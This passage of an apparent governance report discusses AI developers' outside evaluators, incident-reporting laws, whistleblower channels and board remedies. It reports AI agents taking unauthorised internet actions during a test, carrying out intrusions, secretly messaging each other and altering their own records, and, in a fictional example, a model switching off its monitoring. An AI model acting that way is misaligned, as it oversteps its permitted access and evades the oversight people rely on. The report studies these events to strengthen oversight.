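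Outside testing can also cause the accidents it is meant to prevent. On 4 August 2026 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes this incident and the three intrusions by its models that the company had disclosed five days earlier. Those intrusions began when somebody misconfigured an outside evaluator's test environment. Evaluators who run dangerous tests need containment and monitoring at least as good as the developer's. But because the institute saw the behaviour and published it, the public didn't have to rely on Anthropic to find out.

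### What companies must report by law

| Law | Deadline for reporting an incident | Other access to information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Summaries of the company's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The company's published safety framework |
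| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate the model |

California's reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The narrow definition of an incident matters more than the deadlines. Under SB 53, theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts only if someone dies or is injured, and the same is true of loss of control over a model. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts. So does a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

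The Hugging Face intrusion may not meet any of these conditions. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage close to $1 billion. The agents' attempts to alter their own records come closest, but lawyers could dispute whether these deceived the developer or demonstrated a greater catastrophic risk.

If it did count, California's deadline would have fallen on 4 August, because OpenAI connected its models to the intrusion on 20 July. That was two weeks after the company disclosed the intrusion publicly. If the deadline had run from late May, when a team first saw agents exchanging messages, the report would have been due in mid-June, about a month before the break-in. But nobody in May would have called those messages a critical safety incident. New York's 72-hour deadline wouldn't have helped either, because most of the delay came before anyone at OpenAI recognised what was happening.

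The summaries of internal risk are more promising because they are due even when nothing has gone wrong. They give California some view of models that the public never sees. But each one summarises the company's own assessment, and SB 53 doesn't entitle the office to inspect the logs behind it. If a company never assessed its hacking tests, the summary could omit them without being false.

SB 53 also requires the office to take reports of critical incidents from members of the public. A company whose servers have been attacked can therefore report it to the state directly, even if the developer has noticed nothing.

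The EU has the strongest powers to obtain information. Its AI Office can require a developer to hand over documents. If these aren't enough to judge whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request the source code and access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means. But the AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the office might have struggled to get access to the prototype behind the July intrusion.

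The office also needs people who know what to ask for. Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed technical rules. They recommend that regulators and third parties together supervise companies closely while governments urgently build their own expertise.

Investigators who arrive after an accident depend on the company having kept its records. After the Hugging Face breach, fifteen state attorneys general demanded in a letter that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant documents, data and communications and protect employees who reported wrongdoing, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. A company that kept deleting logs after receiving such a letter would struggle to justify it to a judge, even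 though the letter isn't a court order.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

A board might conclude that it should simply have more people checking. Whether this helps depends on where they get their information.

Suppose a developer has 100 safety problems and two channels for finding them, each of which catches 60 percent. If the channels are independent, a problem missed by one is no harder for the other to find. The first then catches 60 problems and the second catches 60 percent of the remaining 40, or 24, for a total of 84.

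Now suppose that both channels are reviewers who read the same company data, and that 25 of the 100 problems don't appear in it. Each reviewer catches 80 percent of the 75 that do appear, which is 60, the same number as before. But the second reviewer can add only 80 percent of the 15 that the first one missed, which is 12. Together they catch 72, and neither can find the 25 that aren't in the data.

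| Channels | Problems caught out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Two independent channels, each catching 60 percent of all problems | 84 |
| Two reviewers of the same company data | 72 |
| Three reviewers of the same company data | About 74 |
| Two reviewers of the same data, plus a weak independent channel that catches 30 percent of all problems | About 80 |

A third reviewer of the same quality adds only two or three problems, and even a hundred reviewers would find no more than 75. An independent channel that misses 70 percent of problems adds about eight, because it can find some that the company's data leave out. A board with money for one more check should usually spend it on a new source of information, even a poor one.

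The real situation may be worse than the example, because the missing quarter is unlikely to be a random sample. Problems tend to be absent from a company's data when nobody switched on a monitor or when a model concealed what it did, and a board would especially want to know about these problems.

In July 2026 the independent information came from the victim of the attack, Hugging Face. The later investigation by METR and Redwood Research helped explain the attack, but it began only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm. By contrast, Anthropic's August report includes a review of the company's misalignment assessment by its own model, Claude. Claude may well catch errors of reasoning, but it is probably less likely than any other reviewer to have a separate source of information.

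### Dependence, secrecy and cost

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic says a good evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

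Critics mainly doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for accountants. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan attack, raises a similar point, citing the New York Post. METR grew out of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and Christiano once shared a house with Dario Amodei.

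METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates. It does accept access to their models and free use of them, and it could evaluate little at a company that withdrew that access. In all four of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports described here, METR agreed with the company's overall rating. That could reflect its dependence on access, or the ratings could have been right. The reviews also contain criticism that an evaluator beholden to the company would probably have softened, such as the finding about the early-warning threshold.

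Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. A bank can't dismiss its examiners, but METR can work inside Anthropic only with Anthropic's consent. METR also can't order the company to do anything, so its findings matter only if somebody with authority acts on them. Experts quoted by CNA were worried that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. A board could address much of this by having its independent directors, or the trust or nonprofit above them, choose the evaluators and decide when to end the contract.

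The disagreement over secrecy has narrowed somewhat. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Under the terms Anthropic then announced, it can't veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need approval to publish.

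Even METR has no access to customer data, details of model architecture or legally privileged information. Lack of access to privileged information could matter a great deal, because companies often have lawyers run the investigation after a serious incident, and privilege may then cover some of the most useful documents.

McCandlish's worry about helping rivals is a fair reason to keep some evidence from the public, but not from Anthropic's directors and trustees, who already have a duty to protect the company's secrets. An evaluator could publish a redacted report and send the full one to them and to a regulator that can keep it confidential. Outsiders would still have to take some conclusions on trust, but the people able to order a hold could read the full report.

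The cost is small for a company that raised about $94 billion in its stock market listing, but expert attention is much scarcer than money. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with the documents, and wants the number of embedded evaluators to grow as the models become more capable. John Strand, who owns another security firm, was delighted by the announcement and pointed out that a model going rogue is also a business risk.

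Krell is surely right that six people can't check everything. They could still sample the most dangerous work, such as tests that run without the usual safeguards, as long as they choose the sample themselves.

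## How staff can report safety concerns

Anthropic has let six outside researchers into its offices, but its thousands of employees see things that a visitor wouldn't think to ask about. An employee may know that a colleague switched off a monitor to meet a deadline, or that the board papers leave out a test's worst result. Most people would tell their manager, and usually that is enough. A reporting channel is for cases in which the manager caused the problem or doesn't want to delay a release.

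### How a report reaches an independent director

An engineer at Larkfield, a fictional developer, has found that a model switched off its monitoring in 3 of 400 test runs. The release is ten days away, and her manager says the three runs were a logging fault.

A good channel for safety concerns accepts reports in writing, by phone or in person, and from contractors and former staff as well as employees. An outside supplier often runs the website, so that staff can use their own phones instead of company laptops. A channel fails when staff don't know about it or don't trust it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, has interviewed current and former insiders. AIWI's *AI Companies* reports that many of them didn't know about or understand their company's reporting system. One person who answered its survey expected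 "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. A former insider said that managers automatically heard when somebody took the training on how to report. These accounts come from people who chose to talk to AIWI, so they can't show how common the problem is.

If an employee reports anonymously, the supplier's reporting software gives her a password and a mailbox, through which investigators can question her without learning her name. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) states that the company can't use the metadata of an anonymous report to identify its author. But the software can't hide her identity if her report relies on logs that only four people have seen. An investigator can protect her a little by requesting several teams' logs at once, so that the request doesn't point to her team.

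Whoever then judges how serious the report is should be outside the engineer's chain of command and know enough to see why three runs in 400 might matter. Such a person is hard to find, because the people who best understand the result probably work for the same executive as she does. A company can instead pair a compliance officer with a technical expert from another group or from outside the company. AIWI also runs a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information, so an engineer can find out whether her worry is reasonable before she reports it.

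Triage can also be too slow. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, but its policy sets no specific deadline for safety concerns. On a 30-day timetable, Larkfield's engineer could get her first substantive update almost three weeks after the release. A safety channel therefore needs a faster process for reports about a model that is about to be released, and someone on duty who can ask for a short delay.

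The investigator should be able to get logs and documents without asking the manager under suspicion. OpenAI investigates allegations of misconduct this way, but not safety concerns, unless they also involve a violation of law or an intentional violation of policy. For other safety concerns, its compliance team consults experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The policy expressly doesn't treat this as a formal investigation. OpenAI has a sensible reason, since many safety concerns are disagreements about research that no compliance officer could settle. Months before the Hugging Face intrusion, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. If they had used the official channel, the compliance team could have followed the policy fully and still closed the case after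 finding that the executives knew about the problem and had made their decision.

The engineer also needs to hear back. If she hears nothing, she will probably assume the company has buried her report, and may give up or call a journalist. Investigators often can't tell her whether they disciplined anyone, but they can tell her what they checked and whether the company changed anything. They should also find out how her manager treats her afterwards. OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing certain cases, which would catch a dismissal but perhaps not a poor performance review eight months later.

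Everyone who has handled the report so far works for the chief executive. If the report is about him, it should go straight to an independent director who has his own lawyer and budget. The website can ask the reporter whether anyone on a list of senior people is involved and, if so, send the report to the director without passing it through the company. The executives who complained to OpenAI's board about Sam Altman in 2023 had to approach directors privately.

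Since 2002, American law has required the audit committee of a listed company's board to have a procedure for employees to complain confidentially and anonymously about accounting and auditing. A board's safety committee could run a similar procedure for complaints about models.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "right to warn"

Until 2024, the contracts that some staff signed on leaving were a more obvious obstacle to raising concerns than poor reporting channels. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, announced his resignation in April 2024. OpenAI wanted him to sign an agreement that included a promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement clause). He refused, although he expected to lose shares he had already earned, which made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* cites press estimates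 that the shares were worth $1.7 million to $2 million.

The agreement also barred signatories from mentioning that it existed. Kokotajlo could talk about it because he hadn't signed. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), the terms would essentially have indefinitely barred former employees from criticising OpenAI, even on the basis of public facts. More than 500 people may have signed such agreements.

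On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and the next day Altman said that OpenAI wouldn't take back anyone's earned shares. He apologised and said he hadn't known that the agreements allowed it. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had known about and approved the provision. OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreement and released former employees from it, except where the promise was mutual. Anthropic had used similar terms in its standard severance agreements. In July its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company had been removing them since 1 June and wouldn't enforce the old ones.

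On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection wasn't enough because it focuses on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up an anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and outside experts, and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that staff should use the anonymous process first, once an adequate one existed.

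OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, opened about two months earlier. In July whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, to investigate OpenAI's agreements. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* reports their allegation that the company had made employees waive their right to federal whistleblower rewards. The SEC hasn't announced any action in response.

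Signing the letter doesn't seem to have ended careers. Neel Nanda stayed at Google DeepMind, where he leads a research team, and two former OpenAI employees who signed, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler, later joined Anthropic. But several companies wanted to hire these researchers, and a contractor who tests models for an hourly wage would have less reason to feel safe.

### What the companies have published since

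In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its reporting policy. It replaced the three-page policy with a thirteen-page one in January 2026. AIWI had given OpenAI thirteen recommendations on the old version, and AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the new version at least partly addressed eight of them. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations.

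The revision made safety concerns a separate category and gave the compliance team the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* had criticised the earlier arrangement, in which reports went through the legal team that would defend the company against the person reporting. AIWI still couldn't tell how independent the compliance team was of lawyers and executives. It also found no separate route for complaints about senior leaders and no way for employees to appeal an outcome to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Compliance decides whether to refer a safety concern to the SSC.

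Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. It covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on dangerous capabilities. Separate documents, which Anthropic hadn't published, cover other misconduct. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, and reports about him go to the president, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The president is Daniela Amodei, who is also a co-founder and the chief executive's sister. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive is unlikely to regard either Kaplan or Amodei as independent.

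Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies by January 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, still graded the companies from 0 to 10 in its *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* in November 2025, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey.

| Developer | Overall | Range of people protected | Access to the policy | Information on reporting to outside authorities |
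| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 4.9 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The Chinese developer Alibaba scored 0.5, and DeepSeek and Z.ai scored zero. The grades came before Anthropic's publication and OpenAI's revision, so both companies would probably score higher now. The grades are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Four months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had given Google DeepMind 1.54. The company's policy is unlikely to have become three times as good in that time. The assessors more likely saw more of it or changed how they graded it.

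None of the companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives, how many prove justified or what happens to the people who make them. In a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, about 54 percent published some statistics of this kind. Anthropic has promised to monitor its reporting system and have outsiders review it, and AIWI calls it the first frontier developer to make such a promise publicly. Even publishing only the number of reports would help, because if a company with several thousand employees received two in a year, its staff almost certainly aren't using the channel.

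A published policy may also protect staff less than it appears to. AIWI warns that a promise not to retaliate isn't necessarily enforceable, because most American technology workers have contracts that let the company dismiss them at any time for almost any lawful reason. If the company breaks its promise, the employee mostly has to rely on whistleblower law.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to give certain staff a reasonable way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. The developer must update the reporter every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the reporter accuses of wrongdoing.

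This lets directors see staff concerns without relying on an executive to choose what to show them. The law, as AGORA reproduces it, refers to the "disclosures and responses" themselves, so a manager's summary is probably not enough. At OpenAI, the chair of the SSC receives what the commercial company's directors regularly receive, so he should get the reports too. But a warning that an engineer files on 2 January can lawfully take until the end of March to reach the board. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy doesn't commit the company to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports, though it may provide both in practice.

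Protection against retaliation depends on the employee's job. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected when they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or is creating a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. They can report this to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. An older California law protects other employees, but only when they report suspected violations of law.

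Nobody yet knows how many people SB 53 protects. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research institute LawAI, suggests that a broad reading could include everyone who works on information security, while a narrow one might include only part of the safety team. Contractors have no protection because legislators removed them from the bill in late amendments, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Outside evaluators aren't protected either. Developers often use contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models, so some of the people most likely to find a problem are among the easiest to dismiss.

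A covered employee who sues has a fairly strong position. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues into silence. If she wins, the judge can make the company pay her legal fees. The state's penalty for retaliation is only $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for breaking SB 53's other rules.

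LawAI also found that the wording lets an employee use the anonymous channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but protects her against retaliation only if she has reasonable cause. Someone who is honestly wrong on thin evidence can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and dismisses her.

### A serious danger that breaks no law

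Suppose a Larkfield researcher studies how the company's model answers medical questions. She estimates that over the next year it will lead about 200 people to take a fatal dose of a medicine, one at a time and in different places. Larkfield's published safety framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and contains no promises about medical advice. The managers read her analysis, disagree with it and keep the model on the market.

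Her concern isn't a catastrophic risk under SB 53, which requires a single incident of a listed type. Two hundred separate overdoses are not a single incident, and bad medical advice isn't on the list. Larkfield also hasn't broken its framework or lied about it. Unless she can point to another law that Larkfield is violating, the company may be free to dismiss her for telling the attorney general.

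LawAI makes the same point with the example of a risk of 49 deaths, which would fall short of the law's threshold of more than 50 even if the deaths came from a single incident of a listed type. New York's general whistleblower law, by contrast, can protect staff who report significant harm to one person. The list of incidents also leaves out other large dangers, such as a cyberattack that a model carries out on a person's instructions.

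The gap could matter in a case like the one in July 2026. An OpenAI engineer who noticed in May that agents were leaving messages for one another would have had trouble showing reasonable cause to expect 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The engineer might have argued that OpenAI was breaking its own framework, but the framework applies to internally used models only "in some cases". The engineer could still have reported the messages, but without being sure of legal protection.

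Legislators had some reason to protect only a narrow set of reports. If employees could take every dispute about a product to the state, officials would have to sort through thousands of complaints, many containing trade secrets. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers had lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these could expose such secrets, although Anthropic supported SB 53. SB 53 already addresses this concern by exempting employees' reports from California's public records law. New York's approach, which is based on the danger rather than the number of victims, would protect Larkfield's researcher without giving her any right to publish what she knows.

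### Protection in Europe and under federal law

The EU's AI Office runs an online tool where people with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can report anonymously in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The office is supposed to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Before then, many people who used the tool had to rely mainly on its confidentiality for protection.

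The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, job applicants, former employees and shareholders. It can also protect relatives, which would matter around San Francisco, where both members of a couple may work in AI. But its protection depends on EU law, and most frontier researchers work in the United States. An engineer in San Francisco may be able to report to the AI Office, but she can't rely on the directive to get her job back if she is fired for it. Someone in Europe could also face the same difficulty as the Larkfield researcher, because the report must concern a breach of the law.

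American federal law has no equivalent for AI. The Dodd-Frank Act protects people who report securities violations, but the Supreme Court has ruled that the Act's ban on retaliation doesn't cover people who report only to their company and not to the SEC. Other federal laws protect some internal reports, mostly about fraud. An employee of an AI company might use these laws if the company had misled investors about safety.

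Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with sponsors from both parties. It would protect employees who report AI risks in good faith, stop companies from enforcing agreements that forbid such reports, and let employees sue in open court even if their contracts require private arbitration. Employees who won could receive double back pay. Congress had not passed the bill by mid-2026, and it will lapse if it is still pending when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

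### Evidence from other industries

The best evidence on internal channels comes from ordinary companies. Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using data from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems and now supplies Anthropic's. Companies whose staff used the systems more went on to face fewer and smaller lawsuits and government fines. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with about 7 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20 percent lower settlements over three years.

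The result suggests that a high number of reports is often a healthy sign, and a board that treats a low number as good news may be making a mistake. But the study didn't assign reporting systems at random. Well-run companies probably both encourage reports and get into less trouble, so better reporting may not have caused all of the difference. Most of the reports also concerned matters such as harassment, theft and accounting, which investigators know how to check. The findings therefore apply reasonably well to a report that someone switched off a monitor, but they provide little evidence about whether a channel could resolve a disagreement over a model's hidden aims.

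The evidence on retaliation is more discouraging, but easy to misread. AIWI cites research by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn and colleagues, who found that people who had reported internally accounted for more than 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most whistleblowers report internally first, as did about three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021, so internal reporters would make up most retaliation cases even if reporting internally added no danger. The 90 percent figure therefore doesn't measure how likely they are to suffer retaliation.

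If both figures described the same group of people, 75 percent of the reporters would account for 90 percent of the retaliation, and they would be three times as likely to face it as the others. This is only a rough indication, because the figures come from different groups. The reason may simply be that managers can't punish someone for reporting if they don't know who reported.

AIWI therefore advises insiders to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern, even internally. This is sensible for the employee, but it can delay a report that the board needs quickly, such as one about a model due for release in ten days. A company could shorten the delay by paying for a few hours with a lawyer the employee chooses, without asking what they discussed.

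### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Some staff go public without using internal channels, or after giving up on them. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026), and Senator Bernie Sanders cited them in support of a pause in AI development. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026).

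Coxon's critics focused on his credentials and his publicity. He had spent three years in research at the two companies, but only about four months of that at Anthropic. RedState, a conservative news site, reported that a communications firm with ties to the AI safety movement had worked with him, although he had told Fox News that no third parties were involved in his announcement. If the report is right, it damages his credibility but has no bearing on whether the race is dangerous, as RedState more or less conceded. He did not stand to gain from Anthropic's shares, because he left before he had the right to keep any of his.

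Coxon also said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*. He feared what the pressure to win would do later. An internal channel would have been of little use to him, because he had no incident to report and was objecting to a strategy the company openly pursues. His case is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's channel failed.

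Directors should still want to know when experienced staff think the company's whole strategy is reckless, especially if the head of alignment science agrees. To avoid learning this from posts on X, they could have someone who reports to the board run a yearly anonymous survey on whether staff trust the company's safety decisions and would feel safe challenging one.

The law gives little protection to staff who go public. SB 53 protects reports to officials and to certain people inside the company, but not posts on social media. The EU directive protects public disclosure in limited circumstances, for example when the authorities have failed to act in time or the danger is imminent.

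### Secrets, false alarms and shares

AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than most companies, since a detailed public account of how to bypass a safeguard could help someone build a weapon. But a company that asks its staff to keep quiet in public should give them a private reporting channel they have reason to trust.

Developers also worry about false alarms. Suppose a company of 5,000 people receives 200 safety reports a year, and 190 are false alarms. If each report takes 20 hours to check, all 200 take 4,000 hours, or what two or three people work in a year. That effort is worthwhile even if only one of the other ten reports matters as much as the unmonitored tests at OpenAI did. False alarms do more harm when they accuse a named colleague or delay a release, so investigators should keep names confidential and ask for delays only on evidence that an independent expert finds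 credible.

Companies shouldn't try to reduce false alarms by punishing mistakes. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) expressly protected people whose good-faith concerns later proved unsubstantiated. The 2026 version defines good faith as a reasonable belief and doesn't protect reports that the employee knows are false or misleading. It probably still protects honest mistakes, but the older wording would be more reassuring to a junior engineer.

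Shares are a harder problem because they discourage reports even when nobody threatens anyone. An engineer might have $3 million in shares that vest over the next three years. If she thinks reporting her manager carries a 10 percent chance of losing her job early in that period, the expected cost to her is close to $300,000. Her company faces a $10,000 fine if the state catches it retaliating.

Vested shares that an employee can sell make it easier for her to leave, but they also give her and her colleagues a reason to dislike bad news. Many of the OpenAI employees who demanded Altman's return in 2023 had a share sale at stake. A company can't remove that interest without taking away the shares, but it can take on some of the reporter's risk. It could promise in her contract that her shares will keep vesting for two years after she makes a good-faith safety report, even if she is dismissed,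 unless an independent director finds that the dismissal was unrelated to the report. Some employees would file weak reports to get this protection, and the director would have to reject them.

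## What a board or trust can do short of dismissing the chief executive

Suppose the Larkfield engineer's report reaches an independent director, who thinks the engineer may well be right. If the directors' only remedy is to dismiss the chief executive, they will almost certainly do nothing, and a simple calculation shows why that could be reasonable.

A remedy is worth using when the chance that it takes lasting effect, multiplied by the harm it would avert, exceeds its cost. The numbers below are invented. Harm and cost can be measured in millions of dollars or any other unit, as long as it is the same for both.

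| Remedy | Chance that it sticks | Cost | Worth using when the harm exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dismissing the chief executive | 50 percent | 60 | 60 ÷ 0.5 = 120 |
| Hold on a release | 90 percent | 9 | 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 |

A board that can only dismiss the chief executive will not act on any expected harm between 10 and 120 units. Many warnings probably fall in that range, because directors have to multiply the harm by the chance that the warning is right. Suppose Larkfield's model would do 400 units of harm if the engineer is right, and the directors think there is a 10 percent chance that she is. The expected harm is then 40 units. A hold would have a net benefit of 27 units (0.9 × 40 − 9), while dismissal would have a net loss of 40 (0.5 × 40 − 60).

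With these numbers, the hold is also better for harms above 120, provided it averts the same harm as dismissal. Dismissal has greater drawbacks, so it is better only if the harm would continue under the same chief executive, for example because he misleads the board about one model after another. The 90 percent figure for the hold also depends on the chief executive believing that the directors could dismiss him and stay on the board.

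*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), by the finance researcher Lucian Taylor, estimates how costly dismissal seems to ordinary boards. It models directors who learn about a chief executive's ability from the company's profits and then decide whether to keep him. Large American companies dismissed only about 2 percent of their chief executives a year. To match that rate, the average board in the model had to behave as if replacing the chief executive cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of this to entrenchment, not to real losses for shareholders. The figure depends on the model and concerns profits, not safety. Still, directors who hesitate that much over poor profits, which they can read in the accounts, seem unlikely to act more readily on a few ambiguous safety tests.

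### Ten remedies in order of severity

The full board of a frontier developer can order any of the remedies below, normally by a simple majority. Their ranking is approximate, since a one-day hold can be less disruptive than a six-month investigation.

| Remedy | What would trigger it | How directors check compliance | How it ends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand for records | Managers' account has a gap or conflicts with another source | Compare the records with logs that another team keeps | The directors have complete answers |
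| Outside investigation | The evidence conflicts, or a senior manager may be at fault | Ask the investigators whether they got everything they requested | The full board receives the report |
| Written conditions with a deadline | Everyone accepts that a problem needs fixing | Internal auditors test the repair | The repair passes, or the deadline does and a stronger remedy starts |
| Extra sign-off | Managers waived a safeguard without good reason | Compare approvals with the full list of tests and releases | After an agreed run of sound decisions |
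| Pay tied to safety | Managers keep missing safety deadlines | Independent directors set awards from audited records | At the end of the pay period, often three years |
| Control of budget or computing power | Safety work lacks resources | Usage records from the computing cluster | The backlog of safety work falls to an agreed level |
| Hold on release | Tests leave serious doubt about a finished model | Check which models customers can use | The model passes named tests and the directors approve |
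| Hold on training or internal use | The danger arises before release | Cluster, network and access records | As above, with a restart in stages |
| Transfer of safety authority | The chief executive overrides or misreports safety decisions | The new decision-maker reports straight to the board | The board reviews the change and votes to reverse it |
| Suspension | The chief executive obstructs an investigation | The company closes his accounts and staff report any instructions | On a fixed date, with his return or dismissal |

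### Questions and conditions

A director can demand records without anyone else's vote. Delaware law lets every director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to their role, and the Court of Chancery can enforce this right. Managers rarely refuse outright, and are more likely to answer the question as narrowly as they can or to send thousands of pages the night before the meeting.

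A summary can badly mislead a board, as Wells Fargo's independent directors later described. In May 2015, managers told the board's risk committee that 230 employees had been dismissed over improper sales. The directors learned that the number was about 5,300 only when the bank settled with regulators in September 2016. If the directors had asked for the dismissal records, managers would have found it harder to report so small a number.

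An outside investigation works best when the independent directors choose the investigators and read the full report. Otherwise, managers may propose a law firm that already depends on the company for work, or limit the inquiry to one incident when the directors need to know whether there were others. Investigations also take weeks or months, so the company may release the model before the investigators finish unless the directors also order a hold.

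Written conditions have to be specific, because no one can enforce an order to "improve monitoring". A better order would require a working monitor on every hacking test from 30 June, and would require auditors to find no exceptions in a random sample of 60 tests. Managers might still relabel some hacking tests or ask for repeated extensions. So the order should define the tests by what the models in them can do, and state what will happen on 1 July if the auditors find a gap. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can impose such conditions itself, because it has the power to require safeguards.

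A board can let managers keep making decisions but require a second person to agree to them. That person might be a director or an expert the directors appoint. OpenAI's own procedures include a version of this. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model from internal use, followed by a period of restricted access before employees can use it widely as a coding agent. OpenAI runs these tests itself, but a board that distrusted its managers could require an outsider to approve the results.

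Managers can get around a sign-off by splitting a large project into several that each fall below the approval threshold, or by asking late at night for an answer by morning. An approver who gets 300 requests a quarter and has never refused one is probably not reading them, so directors should look at refusals as well as approvals.

### Pay, budgets and computing power

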